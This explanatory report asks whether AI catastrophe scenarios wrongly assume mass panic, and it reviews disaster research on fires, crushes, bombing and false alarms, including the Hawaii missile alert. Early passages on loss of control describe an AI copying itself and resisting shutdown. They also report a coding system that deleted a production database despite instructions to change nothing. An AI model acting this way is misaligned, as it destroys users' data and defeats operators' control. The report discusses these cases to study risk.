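# Do AI catastrophe scenarios wrongly assume mass public panic?

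## The claim, the argument behind it, and what "panic" means

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, for instance through an engineered pandemic or AI systems that people can no longer control. Governments, AI companies and academics write such scenarios to work out which dangers to prepare for. One objection to them comes from the sociology of disasters. Since the early 1950s, researchers in that field have studied how people behave in fires, floods and earthquakes, and they have found that crowds seldom panic. The objection is that if scenario writers assume mass panic, they are portraying the public as disaster films do, and their estimates of harm are too high.

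The complaint predates the current worry about AI. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* argues that American security planning after the attacks of September 11, 2001, also assumed a fragile public. It says this assumption suited organisations that wanted a larger part in crisis management, including the information technology industry, the defence establishment and security think tanks, and that most of these organisations did not know the research.

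### Threat models, misuse and loss of control

A threat model describes, step by step, how a cause could lead to harm. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) compares threat modeling to how NASA thinks about a space mission, where a possible failure only has to be plausible enough to look into, not proven. Some threat models are conditional. Bales, for example, assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world and that change will stay slow enough for people to keep up, and then asks what could still go wrong. An assumption about how the public behaves can enter a threat model in the same way, and it is easier to leave unwritten.

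The word "threat" suggests an enemy, and some definitions of threat modelling assume one. A developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it as working out how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophe. The developer also grants that the path to catastrophe usually depends on many factors outside the AI model, and the public's reaction is one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks involve no hostile person. This report uses "threat model" whether or not a hostile person is involved.

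Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when AI leaders were asked privately which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen that a malicious person might create with AI's help.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and that recovery is difficult or impossible. An example would be a system that copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. Definitions differ on the mildest cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That counts under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, where loss of control includes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct"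 a model. It does not count under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, because the people in charge regained control easily. The stricter definition applies here.

Loss of control can also happen without an AI system fighting back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control. These cases depend on the public behaving very differently from the way it does in the disaster films.

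### The argument

Set out in steps, the charge is this:

1. AI threat models assume mass panic.
2. Mass panic is rare.
3. What holds for past disasters holds for events that AI causes.
4. So the models overstate the harm.

One can check whether AI threat models assume panic by reading them. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. None is listed as ending in mass panic. This is weak evidence that the scenarios don't assume panic, because Stix and colleagues found the mechanisms too intertwined to sort and classified the scenarios by outcome instead, so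 panic could still be a step towards one of those outcomes.

The claim that mass panic is rare rests on field studies, surveys and survivors' testimony. Supporting it requires a fixed definition of panic and evidence about what people did, since news footage and a witness's use of the word "panic" prove very little.

The step from past disasters to AI is the least secure of the three. Evidence for it would have to come from events that were as strange to the people in them as an AI-caused event might be. One example is the survey that American researchers made of German and Japanese cities after firestorms and atomic bombs, which the sociologist Clarke cites in *Panic* (2002). The step would be weaker if AI-caused events had a feature that past disasters mostly lacked and that changes how people act. Duration may be one such feature. Quarantelli's review of the field, *Conventional Beliefs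 and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), deals mainly with behaviour around the time of impact, whereas a pandemic goes on for months and a slow loss of control might take years. Deception may be another, since an attacker with AI tools could send out forged evacuation orders.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a scenario may include a panicking crowd that adds almost nothing to the estimated death toll. The argument also needs the premise that panic causes a good part of the harm, which has to be checked for each scenario.

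### Two definitions of panic

E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, studied panic throughout his career. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) sorts most definitions into two groups. The older group, which comes from everyday speech, equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The other defines panic by behaviour, as flight in which people set aside ordinary social norms, sometimes even the strongest, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Writers who define panic this second way usually add that people flee like this only while they see some chance of escape, which is why crews trapped in sunken submarines do not panic.

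The dictionary definition is closer to everyday speech. Clarke quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines panic as an "excessive feeling of alarm or fear" that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety."

Each definition covers some events that the other does not. Someone who mistakes powdered milk for anthrax, as in stories that went round after September 11, and runs out of the house is panicking by the dictionary definition. The behavioural definition excludes this case because the runner has wronged nobody. A parent who flees a burning house, leaves a child inside and survives fits the behavioural definition exactly. The dictionary definition applies poorly here because the fear matches the danger and the effort to reach safety works.

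The dictionary and behavioural definitions of panic also call for different evidence. Applying the dictionary definition means judging how much fear a danger deserved, generally with hindsight, while applying the behavioural one means finding out how people treated those next to them, which survivors can describe. The finding that panic is rare belongs mainly to the behavioural definition, so a critic who applies that finding to every frightened person in an AI scenario has switched definitions.

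Disaster researchers disagree about whether to keep the word "panic." Quarantelli eventually told Clarke that it was a label from popular discourse and should not be treated as a social science concept. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, would rather keep it and compare the five uses he counts: panic attacks, mass hysteria, panic flight, moral panic, and a general anxiety across whole societies. He roughly guesses that panic flight accounts for 5 percent or less of the scientific literature on panic. Panic attacks affect about 1.7 percent of Americans each year, or several million people, so the claim that panic is rare applies to only one use of the word.

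The working definition here is the behavioural one, slightly widened: panic is flight or other self-protective action that disregards other people and social rules.

### Where panic stops

A person can be afraid without panicking. In June 1999 American Airlines Flight 1420 ran off the runway at Little Rock in a thunderstorm, broke open and burned, and 11 of the 145 people aboard died. One survivor told investigators that "panic set in" once the plane had stopped. By his own account, he then found a hole in the fuselage, tried with several other men to pull it wider, and let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before he left. He was using "panic" to describe a feeling, since his actions were close to the opposite of panic.

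Flight is harder to classify when it looks wild, and footage of a running crowd is not enough to establish whether people panicked. Television showed people running from the collapsing towers of the World Trade Center, and they looked panic-stricken. Clarke argues that nobody would call their fear excessive or their running injudicious, so they did not meet the dictionary definition of panic. Under the behavioural definition, the answer depends on whether they trampled others. Some survivors did report trampling, although Clarke notes that such reports were unusual.

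Hoarding is a borderline case of panic because it hurts other people. Suppose a family hears that a port has closed and buys three months of a child's medicine, leaving none on the shelf for the next family. They have put themselves first, but they aren't panicking, because they queued, paid and broke no rule, and the purchase makes sense if other families are about to do the same. A shopper who knocks someone down to get the last box is panicking.

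Experts disagree about whether bank runs are panic. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, retells the classic case of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing, and he calls their reaction panic. The sociologist Neil Smelser defined panic as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which includes investors who rush to sell, while Quarantelli left financial panics to the economists. The case is hard because the customers' belief is false but their behaviour is still sensible, since a depositor who expects others to withdraw does well to withdraw early. In this report, a run is a rush to withdraw or buy that is sensible for each person once they expect enough others to join. Runs don't count as panic here, partly because calm people can produce them.

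Unrest involves rule-breaking and often fear. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI would cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies softened its effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reported. If laid-off workers stormed a data centre, for example, they would be breaking the law and afraid for their livelihoods, but they would be heading towards the thing they feared, to make somebody change a decision. Such protests and riots are political action, and they can do great damage without any panic.

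"Moral panic" has a different meaning. Sociologists use it for a public outcry, often stirred up by campaigners, against a group or practice that people see as a threat to society's values. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) compares alarm about AI with the standard model of a moral panic. It finds that the two look alike on the surface but that the roles are oddly reversed, because the loudest warnings come from the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build the technology. Whether or not that is fair, it concerns today's debate. Calling worry about AI a moral panic implies that the worriers overreact, while this report examines the charge that they expect everyone else to overreact. Either charge could be true without the other.

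### Four roles, and a test

A public reaction can do several different jobs in a scenario:

- It can be the attacker's aim. Someone uses AI to fake an emergency because they want people to flee.
- It can amplify harm that began elsewhere. A cyberattack cuts the power, and people who rush for fuel or crowd into hospitals add to the damage.
- It can constrain responders. Crowds may block a road that ambulances need, or officials may sit on a warning because they expect a stampede. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives kept even government officials in the dark about its seriousness, to "ease the level of panic and concern." In a case like that nobody has to panic for the harm to occur.
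- It can be an absence that the scenario needs. Jedlička complains that two well-known accounts of gradual human disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

That last complaint is the opposite of the usual one, and disaster research gives it some support. Quarantelli's 2008 review lists two misconceptions about how people behave in emergencies: that they panic and that they are passive. The support is limited because digging neighbours out of rubble is different from organising politically against a technology over ten years.

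The removal test shows how much a scenario depends on panic by taking out the public's panic, leaving everything else in place, and checking how much of the harm remains. If H is the harm in the scenario as written and H₀ is the harm without panic, then panic's share of the harm is (H − H₀)/H. For example, if a blackout kills 1,000 people in a scenario, 50 of them in a stampede, panic's share is 5 percent. Even if a critic is right that the stampede wouldn't happen, 950 deaths remain. In the scenario that Axios heard about most, a pathogen spreads "too silently, widely and quickly to stop", and panic's share could be close to zero. If a forged alarm injures people only by making them trample one another, the share is 100 percent.

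It helps to apply the test to one step at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks a catastrophic pathway into separate questions about what starts the failure, what transmits it, what might limit its spread, how it affects the survivors, and what would make recovery impossible. Each question needs its own evidence. Panic, for example, might help a failure spread without affecting whether humanity recovers.

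Only panic is removed from the scenario. Fear, orderly evacuation, hoarding and runs stay in, even where the scenario's author calls them "panic". Removing every reaction would also stop people from heeding a warning and escaping, which might raise the death toll. The shares can add up to more than the total harm. The forged alarm does no damage without the forgery and none without the panic, so each accounts for all of it. Bales warns about this kind of double counting when harms interact. For most published scenarios the answer can only be rough, because they seldom include enough detail to put a number on H.

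## What people do in disasters, and when crowds do flee

Steady research on how people behave in disasters began in the 1950s, when American government agencies that had to prepare for war with new weapons started to fund it. Before that, Samuel Prince had studied the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, and a few investigators had followed him on their own. Quarantelli published his first papers on panic in 1954 and 1957. From 1963, the main centre for this research was the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University. Its teams travelled to earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and explosions in the United States and about ten other countries.

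### What the field teams counted

In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) used this work, which by then included nearly 100 field studies by the Center, to check the popular picture of disasters. More than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana ahead of Hurricane Carla in 1961, an unprecedented evacuation in recent American history. Yet most residents stayed in their own areas, although 52 percent of the population had more than four days' warning. About 35 percent stayed at home and another 22 percent stayed nearby, mostly with friends and relatives. In a New England city hit by two hurricanes in quick succession, 4 percent of the inhabitants evacuated each time. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965 and people had to leave suddenly, 92 percent of family members left together.

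These figures show that people are slow to leave. They are weaker evidence about how people treat each other once they are running, because nobody would expect panic from someone with four days' warning of a hurricane. For situations where panic is more likely, Quarantelli and Dynes rely on experience. One of them had studied panic for twenty years and could name only a handful of clear cases, outside the military, that involved more than three or four dozen people. Thirty years later, Quarantelli told Clarke much the same about nearly 700 field studies. That is an expert's recollection, and Clarke concedes that there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare, since nobody has surveyed all disasters.

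Building fires come closer to the hard case. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) summarises two studies of them. P. G. Wood surveyed or interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 fires, slightly over half of them in houses. Most had tried to get themselves or others out, fought the fire or raised the alarm. About 5 percent had done something that increased their own risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour. Canter and colleagues interviewed 198 people about 28 fires in houses, larger residential buildings and hospitals. They did find behaviour that wasted time or put people in danger, and traced most of it to people acting on uncertain information while the fire moved quickly. Many of the fires in both studies were in homes, where people usually know each other and the way out, so they are a weaker test than a fire in a packed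 hall full of strangers would be.

### A nightclub fire and the World Trade Center

The Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, caught fire on Memorial Day weekend in 1977, and 165 people died. British newspapers ran headlines such as "Panic Kills 300". Almost all the deaths were in the Cabaret Room, which held roughly 1,200 people and had three exits. The people there were the last in the club to hear of the fire, and the comedians on stage continued their act after the announcement. A few guests went to the front exit, met smoke and flames, and came back. The others filed calmly towards the two side exits. When smoke and then fire entered the room, some people screamed, pushed, or jumped over tables and chairs.

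Clarke, drawing on the sociologist Norris Johnson's research, points out that nobody used chairs to clear a path or dragged weaker people aside during the fire. The staff had no fire training, yet they looked for the source of the smoke, called the fire department and led guests out, and some went back into the burning building for more. According to a survey of survivors, staff helped 76 percent of the patrons get out. Investigators from the National Fire Protection Association found no widespread panic, and Auf der Heide reports no sign that anyone was trampled to death. The room held three times as many people as its exits could handle, and smoke overcame most of the victims before they could get out.

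Under the removal test, panic accounts for almost none of the deaths in this fire. Clarke thinks more people would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner, so more fear might have saved lives. The evidence is incomplete, however, because all the deaths in the room happened near the side exits, and the people who saw the last minutes there most closely did not survive to describe them.

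The evidence from the World Trade Center evacuation of September 11, 2001, is a similar mix of testimony and outcome. A construction worker on the 34th floor of the North Tower spoke of "mass panic" on the stairs. An information architect, whose subway train was arriving beneath the complex when the first plane struck, estimated that 95 percent of the people watching outside were completely calm. These impressions are poor measurements. The outcome is better evidence, because almost everyone below the floors that the planes hit got out alive, which would have been hard if people had been fighting on the stairs. Clarke gives much of the credit to the calm. Time also helped, since the towers stood for 56 and 102 minutes after the impacts, long enough for a crowd to get out even if some people behaved badly. Auf der Heide describes the evacuation after the 1993 bombing of the same buildings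 as orderly too.

### Why most people stay orderly

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and they lead to different predictions about when order should fail.

Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, argues that people in danger look first for familiar people and places, even when that means staying in danger or walking into it. He thinks that separation from loved ones distresses people more than physical danger does. During the air raids on London, children who were with a parent showed no particular signs of distress even after violent scenes, while children separated from their parents by the raids developed serious disturbances. On this account, how people react depends on how much danger they perceive and where their loved ones are. People stay calm when their families are with them, sometimes for too long, and otherwise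 set off to find them. Strangers to the area are the most likely to flee, which fits Quarantelli and Dynes's observation that tourists and other transients made up most of those who left ahead of hurricanes.

Another explanation is that people keep following everyday rules in a disaster. "People die the same way they live", Clarke writes, meaning that they still queue, defer to staff and help the person beside them after a fire alarm sounds. These habits can also be fatal. Researchers found that many victims of the fire at King's Cross underground station in London died because they kept to their routines, for example by heading for the exit they normally used.

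Old ties and good manners don't fully explain why people take risks for strangers. BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009) describes the finding of psychologist John Drury and his colleagues that people in a crowd cooperate when they acquire a shared identity, which the emergency itself can create. Commuters on a train, for example, might begin to see themselves as a group when the tunnel fills with smoke and they are all in the same danger. The theory can be tested, because it predicts that people should help each other less where they don't feel that they share a fate.

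### When people do panic

Panic flight does happen, and researchers broadly agree on the circumstances. Auf der Heide lists four conditions that must usually all be present:

- A person sees an immediate threat of being stuck in a confined space.
- The ways out seem to be closing fast.
- Flight looks like the only way to survive.
- Nobody is there to help.

Quarantelli and Dynes give a similar list and add that the threat must be sudden and aimed directly at the person's life. Few disasters meet all these conditions at once. A hurricane gives people time to leave and many roads to take, and an earthquake is usually over before anyone could run far. Some stadium disasters come closer to meeting the conditions. In 1988 a violent hailstorm drove 30,000 spectators from the open stands of Nepal's national stadium towards locked gates, and more than 100 died. In Ghana in 2001 police fired tear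 gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 whose exits were also locked, and 130 people died. Even in these cases, the locked gates may have caused most of the deaths, whether or not the crowd panicked.

Mawson doubts that the conditions predict flight. Some armies have broken and run across open country, where they had many escape routes. He also cites a 1951 study by Tyhurst of people who learned that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was about to reach them. Only 12 to 25 percent fled. Three-quarters or more moved about in ways that Tyhurst judged aimless and irrelevant. This finding fits neither the films nor a description of disaster victims as sensible. If Tyhurst was right, the common failure in the first minutes is confusion, and confused people fail to save themselves much more often than they hurt others.

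### How a crowd crush kills

Many of the events that newspapers call stampedes are crushes, in which people suffocate while hardly moving. A crush can develop without anyone panicking:

1. People arrive faster than they can leave, and the crowd thickens. At about four people per square metre it can begin to move as one body. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) describes video of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in which hundreds of people swung round in circles that nobody was directing.
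2. At about seven people per square metre, bodies press together and individuals partly lose control of where they go. *Crowd turbulence* (2007), an analysis of video from the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca, reports that people at such densities kept moving because the crowd carried them.
3. Pressure travels through the crowd in waves. According to Fruin (1993), in *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, a wave can lift people off their feet and throw them three metres or more.
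4. People at the back have more room and cannot see the front. They keep walking. When people at the front collapse, a little space opens, and those behind take it as a sign that the queue is moving.
5. Somebody faints or trips. Those around the gap no longer have anyone to lean against, the pressure behind pushes them in, and a pile forms.
6. The people underneath or against a wall cannot expand their chests, and they suffocate. Fruin attributes virtually all crowd deaths to this and almost none to trampling.

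In one Australian experiment, five people pushing together produced a force of 3,430 newtons, roughly the weight of 350 kilograms. After several fatal crushes, investigators found steel railings bent by more than 4,500 newtons of force. At the Ibrox Park football ground in Glasgow, where 66 people died in 1971, police reported a pile of bodies three metres high. Fruin estimates that those at the bottom had 3,600 to 4,000 newtons on their chests.

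Fruin also describes a 1964 accident at a Baltimore stadium that amounts to a natural experiment. Staff reversed an escalator but left a gate at the top that was only one person wide. The escalator kept carrying people to the gate faster than they could get through, and the pile-up killed one child and injured 60. The escalator pushed people forward as the back rows of a crowd normally do, and the passengers' mood made no difference.

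In 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured in a crush at the Love Parade, a techno festival in Duisburg, Germany. Temporary fences had narrowed the space at the top of the entrance ramp from a planned 45 metres to 28, and people trying to leave met people still arriving. In *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd*, Sieben and Seyfried (2023) analysed 136 of roughly 900 relevant statements that police had taken from visitors. They counted mentions, so one witness could contribute several. Breathing problems came up 61 times, fainting 60, waves in the crowd 55, and people piling up on each other 34. Few witnesses had tripped over objects, and Sieben and Seyfried suspect that many of the falls began with people fainting after hours of standing in the heat.

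The Love Parade witnesses reported intense fear but rejected the idea that there had been a mass panic. They mentioned helping more often than any other behaviour. But some had tried to reach a staircase or a light pole, the only visible ways out, by any means and at other people's expense, which is panic under the definition used in this report. This panic came late, after the crowd had reached a lethal density, and most of the victims would probably still have died if everyone on the ramp had behaved considerately.

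### The forecast of breakdown under bombing

Before the Second World War, British planners expected bombers to get through and kill very large numbers of people, and they expected the survivors to break down psychologically. Richard Titmuss records in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history of the war, that in 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by as much as three to one. The public's reaction was the main harm in that forecast, so applying the removal test would have eliminated most of the predicted casualties.

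The bombing did not cause the mass breakdown that planners had expected. Officials instead had trouble getting families to be as cautious as the plans required. Mawson reports that many parents kept their children with them in the cities rather than send them to the countryside, which seriously hampered the evacuation programmes. London alone would be an unfair test, because the raids killed far fewer people than the planners had feared. German and Japanese cities were bombed much more heavily, and the American researchers who surveyed them after the war found terror and anguish but, according to Clarke, little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. The planners correctly predicted the bombing, but they wrongly assumed, with little evidence, that fear would leave people unable to function.

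Writers who otherwise reject the idea of mass panic have cited one wartime disaster as the exception. On the evening of March 3, 1943, 173 people, 62 of them children, died on the stairs of Bethnal Green underground station in east London, which served as an air-raid shelter. No bomb had fallen within two miles. The official inquiry concluded that the crowd had mistaken the noise of new British anti-aircraft rockets for German bombs, surged forward and lost its self-control.

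Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 'stampedes'*, re-examined the inquiry's 85 declassified transcripts, which record evidence taken from 79 witnesses within two weeks of the disaster. The siren sounded at 8.17 p.m., and about 1,500 people entered the shelter in the next ten minutes. Londoners were expecting a reprisal for a heavy British raid on Berlin, and government policy discouraged them from using shelters until an attack was under way, so everyone came at once. The staircase had 19 uneven steps, poor light and no central handrail. A woman with a child fell on the third step from the bottom, and those behind fell over her. Hundreds of people in the dark outside could not see this, and there was no warden or police officer at the entrance to tell them. Crowding at the top of the stairs was normal, and some people guessed that the staff had shut the iron door, as they had done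 before, so the crowd kept pressing forward.

The inquiry had concluded that the trouble began when the rockets were fired, at exactly 8.27. But seven witnesses, five of them police officers, said it had begun by 8.22. Most witnesses with the best view of the fall did not connect it with a surge, and only two said they themselves had mistaken the rockets for bombs. Running for cover made sense anyway, because fragments of anti-aircraft fire were dropping on the streets. Many people outside reported a surge after the rockets, and it probably made the crush worse.

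The reanalysis has its own weak points. Barr and colleagues set out to test criticisms of the panic theory on this case, and a single researcher did the coding. The witnesses also had interests at stake, since 12 of the people who spoke of "panic" had been responsible for managing the crowd, compared with six who had been trying to get in. The reanalysis's strongest evidence is the timing of the fall, because the rockets cannot have caused the blockage if the stairs were blocked before they went off.

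### How far to trust the consensus

Most of this evidence comes from survivors. *The nature and distribution of affiliative behaviour during exposure to mild threat* notes that researchers collected many of the accounts after the event, sometimes years later. Survivors who climbed over others to escape may not volunteer it, and the people they climbed over may be dead. Sieben and Seyfried acknowledge that witnesses may prefer to remember moments of humanity, but their witnesses described their own behaviour much as they described other people's, and some condemned themselves. Video provides a partial check, and so far it doesn't suggest that the accounts omit much brutality.

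The definition of panic matters as much as the testimony. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, describe mass panic as an exaggerated or irrational fear that spreads by contagion and leads to escape that is hasty, unthinking and free of social rules. An event must meet every part of that description to count, so a researcher can conclude that almost any crowd didn't panic by showing that one part is missing, for instance that the fear was reasonable. The fear at Bethnal Green was reasonable, but that doesn't tell us whether people shoved. Barr and colleagues address that with separate evidence that families mostly arrived together and tried to protect their children. A threat modeller cares about injuries and blocked exits, and a crowd can cause both without meeting the full definition.

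Shipwrecks are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the consensus that mass panic is rare. In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012), the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson compared the survival rates of more than 15,000 people in 18 disasters over three centuries. Women survived less often than men, captains and crew survived more often than passengers, and the economists concluded that the best description was "every man for himself". Their data include the dead, whom interviews necessarily miss. But survival rates are only indirect evidence of how people behaved, because crew members know the ship and men may have been stronger swimmers in less cumbersome clothes. The wrecks also fit the conditions for panic flight unusually well, with a closed space, too few boats and rising water. Accounts from the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that ran aground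 off Italy in 2012, describe people both helping and competing with each other.

The consensus is also narrower than it sounds. Auf der Heide notes that most field research took place in the United States and warns against applying it too freely to other countries, though Quarantelli and Dynes had found the similarities abroad more striking than the differences. He adds that community spirit may weaken in slow disasters involving hazardous substances. He has little evidence on disease. The 1918 influenza killed more than half a million Americans by a conservative estimate, and people did not flee the cities. Many resisted masks and bans on gatherings, while volunteers nursed the sick.

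### Crowds that run from nothing

The charge of overreaction is most plausible in false alarms, because there was no danger. *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019* (Barr, Drury and Choudhury, 2022) used a newspaper database to identify 126 incidents in which people wrongly believed that an attack or similar threat was under way. Crowds ran in 26 of them. The running injured 19 people, 16 of them in one incident, while the fights, exploding batteries and other triggers injured 47. Fewer than half of the 26 incidents involved competitive behaviour such as pushing or trampling. The researchers call this behaviour relatively rare, which is generous, though an incident counts even if only one person pushed. Press articles mentioned pushing and trampling more often than the video clips showed them.

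The alarms peaked in 2017, the year terrorists killed the most people in Britain that decade, and they clustered in stations and shopping centres. People seem to have been adjusting to a real risk, but fleeing a false alarm can still be deadly in an enclosed space. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd in a fairly enclosed square mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots, and the flight left three people dead and more than a thousand injured.

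The British incident with the 16 injuries took place on London's Oxford Street on November 24, 2017, the busiest shopping day of the year. Two men fought on an underground platform, some people thought they heard shots, and the police received about 600 reports of gunfire. People ran in waves through the surrounding streets, some as far as Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. For *Explaining a collective false alarm* (2024), Barr, Drury and colleagues interviewed 39 people who had been there and compared their accounts with videos, news articles and social media posts. Twenty had run and 14 had hidden. About half first noticed trouble when they saw other people running. Many hesitated and looked for more evidence, which they often found in the arrival of armed police. Six mentioned pushing, mostly at doorways.

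These interviews took place more than four years later, and the researchers had, for good ethical reasons, turned away volunteers who showed signs of anxiety or depression. This excluded three of the 47 people they contacted, so the sample may lean slightly towards those who coped well. Even so, people came across less well than in studies of real attacks. They helped each other only sporadically, and many felt alone. An earlier comparison of nine real emergencies with two false alarms had found no difference in how people said they behaved, so the lack of a real threat probably doesn't explain this. Barr and colleagues blame uncertainty about the threat. People on Oxford Street did not agree on what the danger was or where it was coming from, they ran in opposite directions, and any stranger might have been the attacker. Staff at one shop took people in while worrying that one of them might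 have a knife. A sense of being in it together appeared mainly in the shop basements, where small groups of strangers waited behind locked doors, sharing phones and food.

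## How a warning becomes action: the 2018 Hawaii missile alert

The crowd on Oxford Street had little to go on except noises and other people running, but in Hawaii seven weeks later, the alarm came from the government. At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, January 13, 2018, the state's emergency management agency warned people across the islands by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to say so on the same channels.

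Hawaii has about 1.4 million residents and, on an average day, 200,000 visitors. A real missile from North Korea would have left them 12 to 15 minutes before impact. The episode is useful to researchers because everyone survived the 38-minute false alarm. They could question anyone who had expected to die, which is not possible after deadly fires and crushes.

### How the alert went out

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcast networks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reports the state's investigation. Their timelines differ by a minute in places but agree on most events.

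The night-shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced missile drill at the 8 a.m. shift change because it would be hard to respond well then. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing shift, and so was not in place to oversee it. At about 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be U.S. Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the drill's script, also included the sentence "This is not a drill."

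The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu that listed test and live alerts together. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and he clicked yes. Phones across the state displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER ..."

State officials at first blamed a wrong click. Wiley could not rule that out because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC, but pointed out that the officer had correctly remembered a sentence that should not have been in the recording. The FCC eventually concluded that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

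The agency discovered the mistake almost at once. Telling the public took much longer:

- 8:09: The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false.
- 8:12: Staff cancel the alert. This stops further transmission, but it neither removes the message from phones nor sends an all-clear.
- 8:20: The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat.
- 8:24: The governor repeats this on Twitter. He had not known his password.
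- 8:30: Staff reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and agree within 45 seconds on which type of message to use for a correction.
- 8:45: The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios.

Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it contained no step for a false alert. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that writing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay. Staff also wrongly believed that they had to consult FEMA before sending one. Hara's wider review for the governor, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (2018), adds that the agency began testing sirens and running drills before finishing its plan for a missile attack. The plan lacked details on where people should shelter.

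### From receiving a warning to acting on it

People rarely act on a warning as soon as they get it. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of several decades of research, they first have to understand the message, believe it, conclude that it applies to them and decide what to do. While they do this, they look for confirmation from officials, the news, neighbours or what they can see outside. Researchers call this search "milling", and it occurs whatever the hazard and whoever sends the warning. Parents also tend to wait until they have their children with them, and some people stop to pack.

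The alert reached people in Hawaii without much trouble. McGinnis testified for the FCC that the four national phone carriers relayed the alert within seconds (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018). Some people missed it because their phones were off, out of range or too old, or they had opted out of alerts.

The alert was harder to understand than its plain wording suggests. According to the National Academies, a good warning covers the hazard, the place, the time, the source and exactly what to do. The phone message named the hazard and the place but gave no source or time of impact, and "seek immediate shelter" is poor guidance for someone who doesn't know what protects against a nuclear missile. The television version gave more detail, including advice to keep away from windows, but it didn't reach people who had only a phone.

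Ling and Oppegaard (2021) surveyed 418 people who had experienced the alert and found that 28 percent had believed it at first, 45 percent had been unsure and 27 percent had not believed it. Months of threats between North Korea and the United States made an attack plausible, but the state's outdoor sirens stayed silent, though some military bases sounded theirs. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs related to the ballistic missile false alert* explain that in a real attack the state sirens would have sounded along with the phone and broadcast alerts. One man told the radio reporter Hiraishi (2018) that everyone in his house had panicked, but that he was sceptical and no sirens had sounded.

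Most people who believed the message readily saw that they were at risk, since it covered the whole state. Some of them still didn't try to protect themselves because they thought nothing they did would make a difference.

Milling then became harder because the agency's phone lines clogged and some calls failed. The emergency number on Oahu, the most populous island, received more than 5,000 calls. The agency first publicly denied the threat 13 minutes after the alert. A real missile might already have landed by then, so anyone who held off sheltering until there was official word might have waited too long. It is hard to say how many people would have got inside in time. *A new dataset on milling time and public perception*, which covers a French test of phone alerts in 2024, notes that measurements of milling are still scarce.

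People who were ready to act often did not know how. *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness*, an Associated Press story in the Christian Science Monitor, describes a Honolulu man who took his family to the guest bedroom and then decided the ground floor would be safer. Students at the University of Hawaii went to marked fallout shelters, found them locked and settled for classrooms.

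By contrast, the officer who sent the alert said he heard a message, believed it and acted, all within about two minutes and without checking with colleagues who knew it was a drill. McGinnis thought that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the episode. Such a rule would make milling compulsory. Checking guards against false warnings but delays action on true ones, and a person who has just received a warning can't yet know which kind it is.

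### How many people took shelter

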